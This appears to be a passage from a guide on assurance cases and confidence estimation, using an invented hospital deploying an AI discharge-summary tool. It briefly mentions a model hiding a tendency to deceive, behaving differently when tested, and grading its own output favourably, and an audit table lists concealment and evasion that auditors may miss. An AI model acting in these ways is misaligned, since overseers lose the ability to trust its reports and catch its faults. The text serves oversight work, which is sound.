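AC1 is an alternative to kappa that estimates chance agreement differently and stays high when almost everything passes. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, recommend it in every case. In their data, three evaluators recorded whether each of 57 clinical trials had assigned treatments to individuals or to whole communities. Observed agreement was 84 per cent, kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. But one evaluator never recorded a community trial, while the others recorded four and six, so there was no trial that all three classified as a community trial.

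For a hospital looking for rare failures, the low kappa is a more useful warning than the AC1 of 0.89, which would reassure a reader even though the two clinicians have never confirmed each other's findings. The hospital should publish the full table of verdicts, because no single statistic replaces it. The Dutch study used AC2, a related statistic for ordered scores. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* cautions against applying the usual verbal labels for kappa to Gwet's statistics.

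Raters can disagree for several reasons, which call for different remedies. A careless rater will often contradict himself when the hospital gives him the same draft a month later without telling him. If the guide is vague, disagreements will cluster around one kind of item, and a clearer rule should reduce them on new drafts. Sometimes two careful clinicians with the record and guide open still disagree about whether the next doctor needs to know that a patient's daughter can no longer lift him. In that case, the definition of the property is itself in dispute. More training could make the raters agree, but only by teaching them one side's answer. The hospital should report the omission rate under both definitions and let the clinical safety board choose between them openly.

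### Estimating what nobody has observed

If the hospital asks five senior doctors in a meeting how many incomplete drafts their colleagues repair on night shifts, the most confident doctor may determine the group's answer. Structured elicitation methods obtain numerical estimates from experts while limiting this influence.

In the Delphi method, experts answer separately, receive an anonymous summary of the group's answers and revise their own, usually over several rounds. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement* objects that Delphi and committees force agreement and so eliminate uncertainty. The objection applies more to Delphi exercises that aim for consensus than to those that report the remaining spread of answers.

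In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each expert privately gives a lowest, highest and best estimate, and says how likely the range is to contain the true value. The group then sees the anonymous answers and discusses the reasons for them and the wording of the question. Each expert privately estimates again, and the facilitator averages the results, so the experts do not need to reach consensus.

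Roger Cooke's classical model adds a test of the experts. They answer the questions of interest and also calibration questions whose true values only the analysts know or will learn later. According to *Attribution of country level foodborne disease to food group and food types*, experts usually give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each quantity. With 20 calibration questions, about 18 of the true values should fall between a well-calibrated expert's outer percentiles, nine on each side of the median. The analysts score how well the results fit that pattern. They also score how narrow the expert's ranges are, since anyone can capture the true value with a wide enough range. Experts who do well on both get more weight.

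Suppose one doctor estimates that colleagues on night shifts repair 55 to 65 per cent of incomplete drafts, and another estimates 20 to 70 per cent. On the calibration questions, the first doctor's ranges contained 9 of 20 true values and the second's contained 18. Cooke's method would give the second doctor nearly all the weight. The hospital needs a repair rate of at least half, and the second doctor's range includes much lower figures, so the elicitation does not support the subclaim, though it does give the hospital a good reason to observe night shifts.

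Such overconfidence is common. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013) collected more than 13,300 stock-market forecasts from American financial executives over ten years. The executives gave ranges that they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the actual return, but only 36 per cent of the ranges did. Weather forecasters do much better when predicting rain, probably because they learn the next day whether they were right, whereas doctors who sign discharge summaries seldom hear what they missed.

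Weighting experts by their performance on calibration questions seems to help. *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments of twenty-first century sea-level rise”*, which defends the use of Cooke's method, cites a check on 62 elicitation studies. The researchers set weights using some of the calibration questions and tested the weights on the rest. The commentary presents the results as support for performance weights over equal ones. Because the check used only calibration questions, it can't show that skill on them carries over to the questions of interest.

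*Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* requires calibration questions to relate closely to the quantity being estimated. A hospital can find such questions in its past audits. The requirement is hardest to meet for the most difficult claims about AI, such as the probability that a new model has a hidden tendency to deceive its users. Nobody has a set of similar cases with known answers, so experts have no track record of making such estimates.

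### Language models as graders

Reading hundreds of drafts is slow, so many developers now have a language model grade outputs. This automates the test, but whether the score tracks the property still depends on people, who must write the grading guide and show that the model's verdicts match those of competent raters. Earlier attempts to learn a test oracle from data also depended on people. Fontes and Gay (2021), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate Test Oracles*, reviewed 22 studies, almost all of which trained models on labelled examples, and noted that assembling these examples may take significant human effort.

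Model graders do best when the question is narrow. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), a jury of ten language models judged whether given facts were present in clinical summaries. Its verdicts agreed with the majority of seven physicians at a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. The confidence intervals overlap, so the result supports the claim that the jury is no worse than a single physician more strongly than the claim that it is better. The jury only checked for listed facts, which is easier than deciding which facts the next clinician needs.

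*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) finds the same pattern across studies. Agreement ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 for structured tasks such as extracting data, from 0.64 to 0.79 for summaries and reports, and from 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning about diagnosis or safety. Physicians did not agree with each other much more than this on the complex tasks, so a model could hardly have agreed with all of them.

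A grader that works on one task may fail on another. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) tested eight models as graders on five clinical tasks, and none matched the agreement between physicians on all five. On one set of diagnostic cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with physicians 68 per cent of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 agreed with them 28 to 30 per cent of the time. But on emergency cases, Claude's agreement with physicians was slightly higher than their agreement with each other. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison in which the best of five graders reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and recommends validating each criterion separately.

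Graders may also favour their own work. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) compared specialists' rankings of AI tools with those of three language models, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.467, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.267 and GPT-5.5 scored −0.200, partly because it rated itself highly. The models mostly agreed with the specialists about which tool was best, but reported larger differences between tools than the specialists did.

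Some measures of agreement are too lenient to support an assurance case. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) reports that a model and clinicians agreed about omissions in 26 of 30 comparisons, but it counted scores up to two points apart as agreement. On a five-point scale, a grader that gave every draft a 3 would always pass that test. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) proposes a stricter check that uses pairs of notes differing by a single sentence, one with a planted error and one without. This check exposes a grader that flags nearly everything, because it flags the error-free notes along with the faulty ones.

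The hospital could test a grader in the same way, by giving it each draft in its original form and with one needed item removed. Suppose the grader catches 70 per cent of the removals, and then flags none of the 6,000 drafts the hospital produces in six months. The formula gives an upper bound of about 0.07 per cent. But if the grader catches every missing medicine and never notices a missing fact about home life, its results on the 6,000 drafts provide no evidence about whether facts about home life are missing. As with the filter, clinicians still have to read a random sample of the drafts the grader passed.

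## Combining the evidence and stating confidence

The hospital has several kinds of evidence: automated tests of the filter, clinicians' reviews of drafts, audits of ward procedure and perhaps a language model's grades. None is enough to support the top claim alone, and they are not measured in a common unit. The board still has to decide how strongly to believe the claim given all the evidence.

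### What a second line of evidence adds

Safety engineers call a case with two or more separate lines of support a multi-legged argument. *Multi-Legged Arguments* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2003) examined how much confidence this diversity adds. Engineers had already used such an argument for the protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. One leg used indirect evidence such as the quality of the design process, the other used direct evaluation of the finished software, and both depended on expert judgement.

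A single leg can be weak because there is too little evidence or because an assumption behind the evidence is false. More evidence of the same kind helps only with the first weakness. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, give the example of a protection system that handles 4,603 test demands without failure. If the test demands are like real ones, an engineer can be 99 per cent confident that the system fails less than once in a thousand demands. Suppose the engineer is only 99 per cent sure of that assumption, and cautiously treats the claim as false whenever the assumption is false. The doubt is then

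0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 ≈ 0.02,

which is twice what it was. A test twice as long would reduce the first term to almost nothing, but no amount of testing brings the total below 1 per cent.

The hospital has the same problem. Finding no omissions in 598 drafts leaves about 5 per cent doubt. Strictly, a confidence level from a sample becomes a probability only when combined with a prior, but a flat prior gives almost the same number. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that the grading guide is too lenient, the total doubt is nearly 10 per cent. Reading thousands more drafts with the same guide cannot bring it below 5 per cent, but asking family doctors what they found missing, without showing them the guide, could reduce it further.

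### Shared assumptions

Bloomfield and Littlewood call two argument legs independent if each alone gives 90 per cent confidence and together they give 99 per cent. They think such independence is unlikely in practice.

Suppose two lines of evidence each have a 10 per cent chance of being unsound, and either one, if sound, is enough to establish the claim. The claim loses its support only if both are unsound. If they are independent, the probability of that is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent.

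Now suppose half of each doubt comes from one assumption that both lines make. There is a 5 per cent chance that the assumption is false, in which case both lines fail. If it is true, each line can still fail for reasons of its own, with a probability q that brings its total doubt to 10 per cent:

0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10, so q ≈ 0.0526.

The probability that both lines are unsound is therefore

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526² ≈ 0.053.

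The joint doubt is about 5.3 per cent, more than five times what it would be if the lines were independent, and nearly all of it comes from the shared assumption. A third line that makes the same assumption would reduce the doubt only to 5.0 per cent. A check that cut the chance of the assumption being false from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would help much more, reducing the doubt to about 1.3 per cent.

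The hospital's clinicians and its language-model grader use the same grading guide and rely on the same record, which contains only what staff have entered, so they can make the same errors. Shared errors can survive a lot of checking. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study of measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light, made over more than a century. Physicists around the world checked each other's work and still overstated its accuracy.

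### When favourable evidence lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled a two-legged argument about a safety system. The legs were testing and formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. They studied the case in which the tests find no failures and the proof succeeds. With one plausible set of starting beliefs, the second leg cut the doubt left by the first to a third. With other starting beliefs, adding the second leg lowered confidence, even though its result was entirely favourable.

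An invented example shows one way this can happen. Of 1,000 hospitals, 900 have a sound grading guide and 100 have one so lenient that nobody using it ever records an omission. In each group, half the hospitals have a good model, which omits something in 1 in 400 drafts, and half have a poor one, which does so in 1 in 10. Clinicians read 90 drafts and find no omissions, then a language-model grader using the same guide reads another 640 and also finds none. For simplicity, the clinicians and the grader catch every omission that the guide recognises.

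| | Hospitals at the start | Clinicians find nothing | Grader also finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound guide, good model | 450 | 360 | 72 |
| Sound guide, poor model | 450 | 0 | 0 |
| Lenient guide, good model | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Lenient guide, poor model | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Share with a good model | 50% | 89% | 71% |

With a sound guide, even a good model has only a 20 per cent chance of getting through 640 drafts without an omission, whereas a clean result is certain with a lenient guide. The second result, which was clean, therefore makes it more likely that the guide is lenient, in which case the clinicians' result is also worthless as evidence. The grader's result alone would have raised confidence from 50 to 74 per cent.

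Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this happens when real experts judge real systems. The hospital can guard against it by planting omissions, as long as some of the omitted facts are ones the guide may have neglected. If the grader catches those omissions, a lenient guide is a much less likely explanation for the clean result.

### When every subclaim has to be true

A second leg of the argument can make up for a fault in the first. But when every subclaim must be true for the top claim to hold, each one adds another way for the top claim to fail.

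Suppose a claim needs ten subclaims and the team is 95 per cent confident in each. If the subclaims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If nobody knows how they depend on each other, the team can guarantee only 50 per cent confidence, because ten doubts of 5 per cent can add up to 50 per cent. Confidence could be as high as 95 per cent if the subclaims are either all true or all false. To guarantee 95 per cent for the whole claim, the team needs 99.5 per cent confidence in each subclaim.

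*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* examines a small part of an argument that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That part has seven components, and 95 per cent confidence in it requires about 99.3 per cent confidence in each component. According to the paper, it is doubtful that anyone could reach such figures where the components are judgements about the future.

The same paper considered a claim that a developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. To do so, the developer would have to detect a new kind of attack within a day, revise the safety case within five days and take the system offline within one more. The estimated probabilities for these steps were 48, 81 and 56 per cent, which multiply to 22 per cent. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) points out that multiplication is exactly right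 here, because each estimate assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

For other arguments it is wrong, and Bloomfield and Rushby give a different formula for each way that subclaims can relate to their parent claim. Their example has three subclaims, held with 90, 85 and 80 per cent confidence.

| How the subclaims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the parent |
|---|---|---|
| All necessary, dependence unknown | Add the doubts | At least 55% |
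| All necessary, independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each step builds on the last | Multiply conditional confidences (90, 89 and 95%) | 76% |
| Each covers a separate situation | Average, weighted 50, 30 and 20% | 86.5% |
| One contains all the support that the others give | Take the highest | 90% |
| Each supports the whole parent claim, doubts independent | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

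The same three estimates can thus produce a combined confidence anywhere from 55 to 99.7 per cent, so an assessor cannot interpret the figure without knowing how the subclaims relate.

A weighted average is correct when only one of several situations will arise. For example, if a car will meet a dry, wet or icy road, confidence in a safe journey is the weighted average over the three. Bloomfield and Rushby also use it for claims split by hazard. In their example, confidences of 90, 95 and 80 per cent have a weighted average of 90.5 per cent. But if the parent claim requires the third subclaim to be true, nobody can reasonably be more than 80 per cent confident in the parent claim. The hospital's top claim needs all four of its subclaims, so an average would overstate the hospital's confidence.

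### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node represents something uncertain and each arrow shows that one thing depends on another. The analyst gives each node probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing to it, and software calculates the rest. The example of the 1,000 hospitals is a small network, in which the guide and the model both point to each of the two results. The advantage of a Bayesian network is that a shared assumption gets its own node. An ordinary argument diagram doesn't show these dependencies, so somebody who understands the system has to add them by hand.

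Bloomfield and Rushby use a network to estimate how often tests would pass an incorrect system when the test oracle may be wrong. They estimate 33 per cent, falling to 13 per cent if engineers first insist on a specification that is easy to test. They describe the inputs as "plucked from the air" and say that the relationships matter more than the values.

The paper's published answers do not follow from its inputs. Its table lists a 30 per cent chance that an incorrect system judged by a bad oracle will pass, but the published answers are reproducible only if that entry is about 86 per cent. With 30 per cent, the answers are about 14 and 8 per cent. The general lesson still holds, since a better specification makes the tests more discriminating in either case. But an assessor who had compared the published 33 per cent with a limit would have based a decision on a wrong table entry.

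### Dempster-Shafer belief functions

A single probability cannot distinguish an expert who has good evidence on both sides from one who has hardly any evidence. Dempster-Shafer theory separates the two by letting people assign part of their belief to "don't know". Suppose a clinician assigns 0.6 to the claim that the summaries are complete, 0.1 to the claim that they are incomplete, and 0.3 to "don't know". Belief in completeness is then 0.6, and its plausibility, which is 1 minus the belief that they are incomplete, is 0.9.

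Dempster's rule combines independent sources by multiplying their assignments, discarding the contradictory combinations and rescaling what is left. If a second clinician gives the same three numbers, the belief that both support is

(0.6 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.6 × 0.3) / (1 − 2 × 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 0.82.

If both clinicians formed their opinions with the same lenient guide, this increase is not justified. The rule can also give odd results when sources conflict. In an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99 per cent sure of meningitis and another is 99 per cent sure of concussion, while each gives a brain tumour 1 per cent. The rule discards everything they disagree about, so the combined result is 100 per cent for a tumour.

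Researchers have proposed many replacement rules but have not agreed on one. Bloomfield and Rushby think the theory can help to evaluate a piece of evidence but is poorly suited to the reasoning built on that evidence. In their view, methods based on the theory try to judge simultaneously whether an argument is valid, whether it survives challenge and how strong it is.

### Eliminative argumentation

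Eliminative argumentation expresses confidence as a count of defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. A team that has listed ten and eliminated eight reports "eight out of ten", which is not a probability of 80 per cent. If a reviewer thinks of two more, the count becomes eight out of twelve, although the system has not changed. Counts from two teams are therefore not comparable, and a team that looks harder for doubts can end up with a worse count. The useful part of the result is the list of defeaters, which a reader can examine and add to.

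### Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0 also starts with doubts but is stricter. Assessors first check that the argument is logically sound, then challenge it with defeaters, and only then calculate a probability, if they wish. They accept a claim when their judgement is indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change it. The team must therefore have resolved every doubt or shown that the risk it poses is negligible. Some uncertainty remains, because sensors may fail and evidence may mislead.

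The method separates evidence from its interpretation. A "measured" claim records the evidence, for example that clinicians found no omission in 598 drafts. A "useful" claim states what the evidence means, for example that fewer than 1 draft in 200 omits a needed item. Inferring the second claim from the first needs its own justification.

To judge that step, assessors use a confirmation measure, which shows how well the evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. One such measure, due to the statistician I. J. Good, is

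log [ P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false) ].

Suppose the hospital is already 90 per cent confident that its reviewers examined the requirements properly. Careful reviewers produce signed minutes 99 per cent of the time, and careless ones 95 per cent of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.04, its logarithm is close to zero, and the minutes raise confidence only from 90 to 90.4 per cent. Now suppose somebody plants errors in the requirements, and that careful reviewers have a 99 per cent chance of catching most of them, while careless ones have a 2 per cent chance. The ratio is about 50, so if the reviewers caught most of the errors, confidence would rise from 90 to 99.8 per cent. An assessor who looked only at the final probability might be satisfied with 90.4 per cent, even though the minutes contributed almost nothing to it.

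If a team decides to live with a doubt, it has to consider the chance that it has misjudged the doubt and the worst that could follow. Bloomfield and Rushby sort residual doubts by risk:

- A significant doubt exceeds the acceptable limit by itself, so the team has to remove or reduce it.
- A minor doubt is below the limit, but many of them together could exceed it. Ten unresolved warnings from a code-checking tool might be tolerable and a hundred might not.
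- Minor doubts are manageable if the team can show that their number and combined severity stay below the limit.
- A negligible doubt poses too little risk to matter even if there are many like it, as with a tool's complaints about layout.

At the end, only negligible and manageable doubts may remain.

This standard is hard to meet for a language model. It was designed for systems that engineers understand almost completely, and nobody understands a language model that well. The doubt that a model may behave differently when tested is credible and would change many decisions. The team can sometimes avoid this doubt by making a narrower claim, for example about what the model can do with read-only access. If the team can't avoid it, the case is unfinished under this method.

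### A test of the calculations

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve published techniques. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or its relatives, and one used weighted averages. The researchers reproduced each technique's own worked example where they could, then changed it to see whether the answer stayed believable. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve. Two of the other three had no example to reproduce, and the third had an example that was unsuitable for adapting.

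Several techniques let good evidence hide bad evidence. Graydon and Holloway tested a Dempster-Shafer technique on a system with 21 hazards, and the top claim scored 0.80. When they changed the evidence for one hazard from good to very bad, the score fell only to 0.77. They then relabelled 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, and the score fell to 0.08.

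Graydon and Holloway tested a Bayesian technique on an argument that a system is safe because its developers had eliminated both listed hazards. With 85 per cent confidence that the list was complete, the technique gave 89.5 per cent confidence in safety. When they cut confidence in the list to 0.1 per cent, it still gave 86.4 per cent. Another technique based part of its score on whether records existed of the reviewers' competence, so two reviewers with a well-documented history of incompetence could receive a high score.

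The proposers had little evidence in favour of their techniques. For one technique, 31 master's students judged short arguments, and the calculated answers differed from theirs by roughly one category on a five-point scale, about as much as the students' own repeated answers varied. But the researchers seem to have used the same data to calibrate the technique and to test it. For another technique, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed after a presentation that it would make assessments more accurate, which shows only that they found it plausible.

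Graydon and Holloway concluded that there is no plausible justification for relying on these techniques to decide which critical systems to deploy, unless there is strong, direct evidence that the results are trustworthy. They suggested testing whether different assessors get similar results from the same argument, whether acceptable arguments for the same system score about the same, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents.

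### The case for quantifying anyway

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, in *Confidence*, had argued earlier that a proper assessment of risk requires a number for confidence. Suppose the hospital is 90 per cent confident in an argument that 1 signed summary in 400 lacks a needed item, and thinks the rate could be 1 in 50 if the argument is wrong. The overall risk is

0.9 × 1/400 + 0.1 × 1/50 = 0.00425,

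or about 1 in 235. Nearly half of it comes from the one-in-ten chance that the argument is wrong, and a board that saw only the figure of 1 in 400 would miss this.

A team that states its confidence as a number can also exchange a strong claim for a weaker one in which it has more confidence. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) gives the example of a team that is 90 per cent confident a system reaches safety integrity level 3, one of the reliability grades in IEC 61508. With further modelling and assumptions, the team might be 99 per cent confident that the system is better than level 2, which may be enough for the decision.

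Stating confidence in words can also mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials understood the phrase "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, which contributed to its failure. They admit that numbers were the problem before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, when managers relied on risk estimates that left out the engineers' worries about seals in cold weather.

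The reply to Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples is that assessors using Assurance 2.0 would never reach the confidence calculation. If the evidence for one of 21 hazards is bad, assessors cannot judge that subclaim true, so the argument is unsound and they send it back. An incomplete hazard list fails in the same way. If someone did the calculation anyway, low confidence in the list would multiply everything else and reduce the result almost to zero.

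This answers those counterexamples, but it relies on assessors noticing the bad evidence before they calculate anything, so it is a reason to trust the assessors more than the number. The three proposed tests also still need to be done, because a worked example cannot show that different assessors would agree or that safer systems would score higher.

Neither side wants a regulator to approve a system because its score passed a threshold, so the disagreement is smaller than it appears. In the March 2026 version of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the calculations as an additional tool, with logic and challenge as the main criteria. Slides by NCC Group (2024) on the same method describe the probabilities as a way to explore assessments and trade-offs, with the verdict left to a written judgement.

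### Keeping a record of doubts

If the verdict depends on how people handled the doubts, later readers need a record of what they did. *Defeater Cards* lists 16 requirements for such records, drawn from 46 papers and grouped under six questions. The hospital might record its doubt about the grading guide like this.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is the doubt? | The guide may leave out facts about home life, so clinicians would pass drafts that lack them |
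| Who raised it? | A family doctor who receives these summaries; the hospital's safety engineer disagreed, and her reply is attached |
| When? | After a complaint, during the trial of version 3 of the guide |
| Where does it apply? | Subclaim 1, and the language-model grader, which uses the same guide |
| Why does it matter? | A patient could go home to someone who can no longer lift him; the doubt assumes that the next clinician has no other source for this |
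| How did the hospital respond? | Care-home nurses revised the guide and clinicians reread 100 drafts. The guide may still lack facts that nobody thought of. Reopen after two similar complaints in a month |

The entry under "where" shows that two lines of evidence share an assumption, which an assessor needs to know before combining them. The last entry states the remaining risk and what would lead the hospital to reassess it. Keeping the engineer's reply also matters, because a rejected objection can become valid when the system changes.

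The paper's two case studies show that people can fill in the cards. Trials with users are still to come, so nobody knows yet whether the cards lead to better decisions.

### When the evidence is mostly judgement

For a claim that depends mostly on judgement, the best approach is a written argument that records its defeaters and residual doubts, as in eliminative argumentation and Assurance 2.0. Calculations can help answer particular questions within the argument. A small Bayesian network can show how much confidence is lost when two legs of the argument share an assumption, and adding up the doubts gives a lower limit on confidence without any guess about dependence. Dempster-Shafer theory can record ignorance honestly, but its rules for combining opinions are too unsettled to support a decision.

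A precise number for the top claim would mislead because small errors in the inputs grow. In the example of ten independent subclaims at 95 per cent, confidence in the top claim was 60 per cent. It falls to 35 per cent if the true figure for each subclaim is 90 per cent, and rises to 90 per cent if it is 99. Few experts can tell these levels apart without a record of similar judgements to check themselves against. Even with such records, the financial executives described earlier were badly overconfident.

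Making the estimates reproducible does not solve this. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes a Delphi exercise in which language models play all the experts, so that outsiders can repeat it and read the reasoning. But as Graydon and Holloway observe, a technique that always reports medium confidence is repeatable and measures nothing. Models trained on much the same text may also make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts.

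Rough estimates are good enough for deciding what to investigate next. The same paper ranks defeaters by how much they could reduce confidence, whether they threaten the logic of the argument, how likely they are to be correct and how much effort it would take to check them. Even if an estimate is wrong by a factor of two, the most important defeater will often stay at the top of the list.

When the hospital reports to its board, it should give numbers where it has counted something and use words for the rest. If clinicians catch 80 per cent of planted omissions and find none in 748 real drafts, the report might read:

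- Fewer than 1 draft in 200 omits an item that our guide counts as needed, at 95 per cent confidence, if clinicians notice real omissions as often as planted ones.
- We do not know whether the guide covers everything that the next clinician needs. Care-home nurses have revised it once.
- In a trial, signing doctors repaired enough of the incomplete drafts. We have not observed them on night shifts, and we have no basis for a number there.
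- The clinicians and the language-model grader used the same guide, so we have not counted the grader's results as separate support.

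## Independent review and sign-off

The hospital's report to its board is candid, but the people who wrote it also wrote the assurance case. Someone else should look for their mistakes before the board decides.

### What a reviewer checks

The Goal Structuring Notation standard uses a four-step review that Tim Kelly of York proposed in 2007, and *LLMs as Judges* sets out the steps in order of difficulty. The reviewer first works out what the argument is, then looks for structural errors such as circular reasoning or unsupported claims. Next, she checks whether the wording is complete and unambiguous. Finally, she asks whether the premises are enough to support the conclusion. A reviewer who starts with the evidence may spend a week confirming a result that supports the wrong claim.

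Many reviews never assess the safety argument itself. The safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Kelly complained that reviewers have to dig the argument out like archaeologists, and that some comment on the presentation instead.

The table below applies a similar order to the discharge-summary case. Each entry on the right is a real weakness in the hospital's argument.

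| Check | Question | What a reviewer could find |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Does the case cover the decision the board has to make? | It covers omissions only, so it offers no protection if the model invents a diagnosis |
| Claim wording | Could the claim be true while patients get bad summaries? | An item counts as missing only if the draft lacked it, so a needed item that a doctor deletes by mistake does not count |
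| Logic | If every subclaim is true, does the top claim follow? | A draft can be up to date when the software releases it and out of date when the doctor signs it hours later |
| Evidence | Does each result show what the case takes it to show? | Doctors repaired omissions that clinicians had planted, and the model's own may be harder to spot |
| Missing hazards | What else could go wrong? | After months of good drafts, doctors may stop checking them |
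| Counter-arguments | What is the best argument that the claim is false? | The clinicians and the model grader share a guide, so if it neglects home life, all their clean results could hide many omissions |

The hospital can fix the logic by having the software check the record again when the doctor signs. The claim's wording is harder to fix, because if the claim covers every missing item, whatever the cause, the hospital needs new evidence about what doctors delete.

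### Four kinds of independence

The electronics safety standard IEC 61508 distinguishes assessment by an independent person, an independent department and an independent organisation, and calls for more independence as the possible consequences get worse. A colleague who did not write the case will notice gaps that its writers no longer see, but she may have the same manager and deadline. A reviewer from another department has a different manager, but both managers may report to a chief executive who has already announced the tool. An outside company has no stake in the launch, but it has a reason to be lenient if it depends on repeat business.

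A reviewer's funding is a separate question from who employs them, because a university researcher who depends on the supplier's grants could lose them by criticising the supplier. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors disclose financial relationships, that standard terms stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that people wait before moving between the industry and its auditors.

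A reviewer also needs access to the evidence. From a 20-page summary of the hospital's case, a completely independent professor could find the first three weaknesses in the table, but she could not tell whether the clinicians really caught 80 per cent of the planted omissions. To check that, she needs the drafts, the patients' records, the original ratings, the list of planted omissions and permission to talk to the clinicians alone. Even then, she might have time to reread only 50 drafts. If she found no mistakes in the clinicians' ratings of those drafts, she could be 95 per cent confident that they had misjudged fewer than 6 per cent of all the drafts. That would rule out very careless rating, but it would not be nearly enough to confirm a limit of 1 in 200.

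### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit for companies that develop the most capable AI models. With each level, the auditor gets more access and has to take less on trust.

| Level | What auditors can do | What they can detect | What they can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Query the model for a few weeks, with safety filters on or off; read selected documents; interview key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documentation | Gaps between documentation and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
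| 2 | Spend months repeating a sample of the company's tests and reading its safety cases, decision records and incident reports | Negligence; cherry-picked results | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Examine any model, process or decision over several years, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
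| 4 | Add unannounced inspections, tamper-evident logs and physical checks of the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At Level 1, an auditor might report that she found no evidence in three weeks of testing that a model can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. At Level 2, she might report that she reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. Level 2 matters most for a safety case that relies on judgement, because the auditor can compare what the case describes with what people did.

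Deeper access helps an auditor verify facts about the company more than it helps her judge whether the model has the required property. A Level 4 auditor could show beyond reasonable doubt that the model used on the wards is the one the clinicians examined, but her access would not make her any better at deciding which facts the next clinician needs.

Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered Level 3 very difficult at best and Level 4 infeasible. They attach "very high uncertainty" to the costs. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and would gain from demand for audits. The invented hospital's reviewer can examine everything on the wards, but the supplier only lets the hospital query the model, so she has Level 1 access to the model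 at best.

### How often reviewers find the flaws

Greenwell, Knight, Holloway and Pease (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, examined three real safety arguments, two for European air traffic management and one for a Swiss nuclear waste repository. They found fallacious reasoning in all three. They used these findings and a general survey of fallacies to compile a list of fallacies for reviewers, including circular arguments, unrepresentative samples, appeals to improper authority and the omission of key evidence.

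The study is good evidence that flaws remain in the published arguments of serious organisations. It can't show what share of flaws a careful reader finds, because nobody knows how many the arguments contained. To measure that share, a researcher would have to plant flaws in a sound case and count how many the reviewers catch, as the hospital did with omissions.

Studies of language models as reviewers have a similar gap. *LLMs as Judges* had four models review four published assurance cases against each of Kelly's four steps, using three styles of prompt and five repetitions, for a total of 960 reviews. The models rated each case from 1 (flawless) to 5 (completely flawed), and their average ratings all fell between 2.5 and 3.75. Despite these similar averages, the models agreed about particular cases roughly as often as chance would predict. Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to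 more than two raters, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15.

Some of the reviews were still useful. DeepSeek-R1 identified that the safety case for an infusion pump included a claim that overinfusion had been dealt with, but nothing to support it. A simple program could also find an empty branch, though it could not suggest what evidence was missing. All four models sometimes made things up, such as parts of the diagram that did not exist. Detailed instructions made the reviews much more informative, but one person scored all 960 for informativeness, coherence and usefulness without an answer key, so the scores do not show how many of the flaws the models found. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

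Two NASA researchers, Graydon and Lehman (2025), had already surveyed the wider field in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*. They found 14 works, eight of which tested whether the proposed use was effective. In one test, a model was given 58 propositions from an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and it fully identified more than half of the defeaters that people had found. But the examples in such tests were small and had been published before the models' training data ended, so a model might have been repeating its training data. They conclude that nobody had yet demonstrated that these tools work. They also ask what the tools should be compared with, because if a model helps by having absorbed common defeaters, a checklist of defeaters might help a human reviewer just as much.

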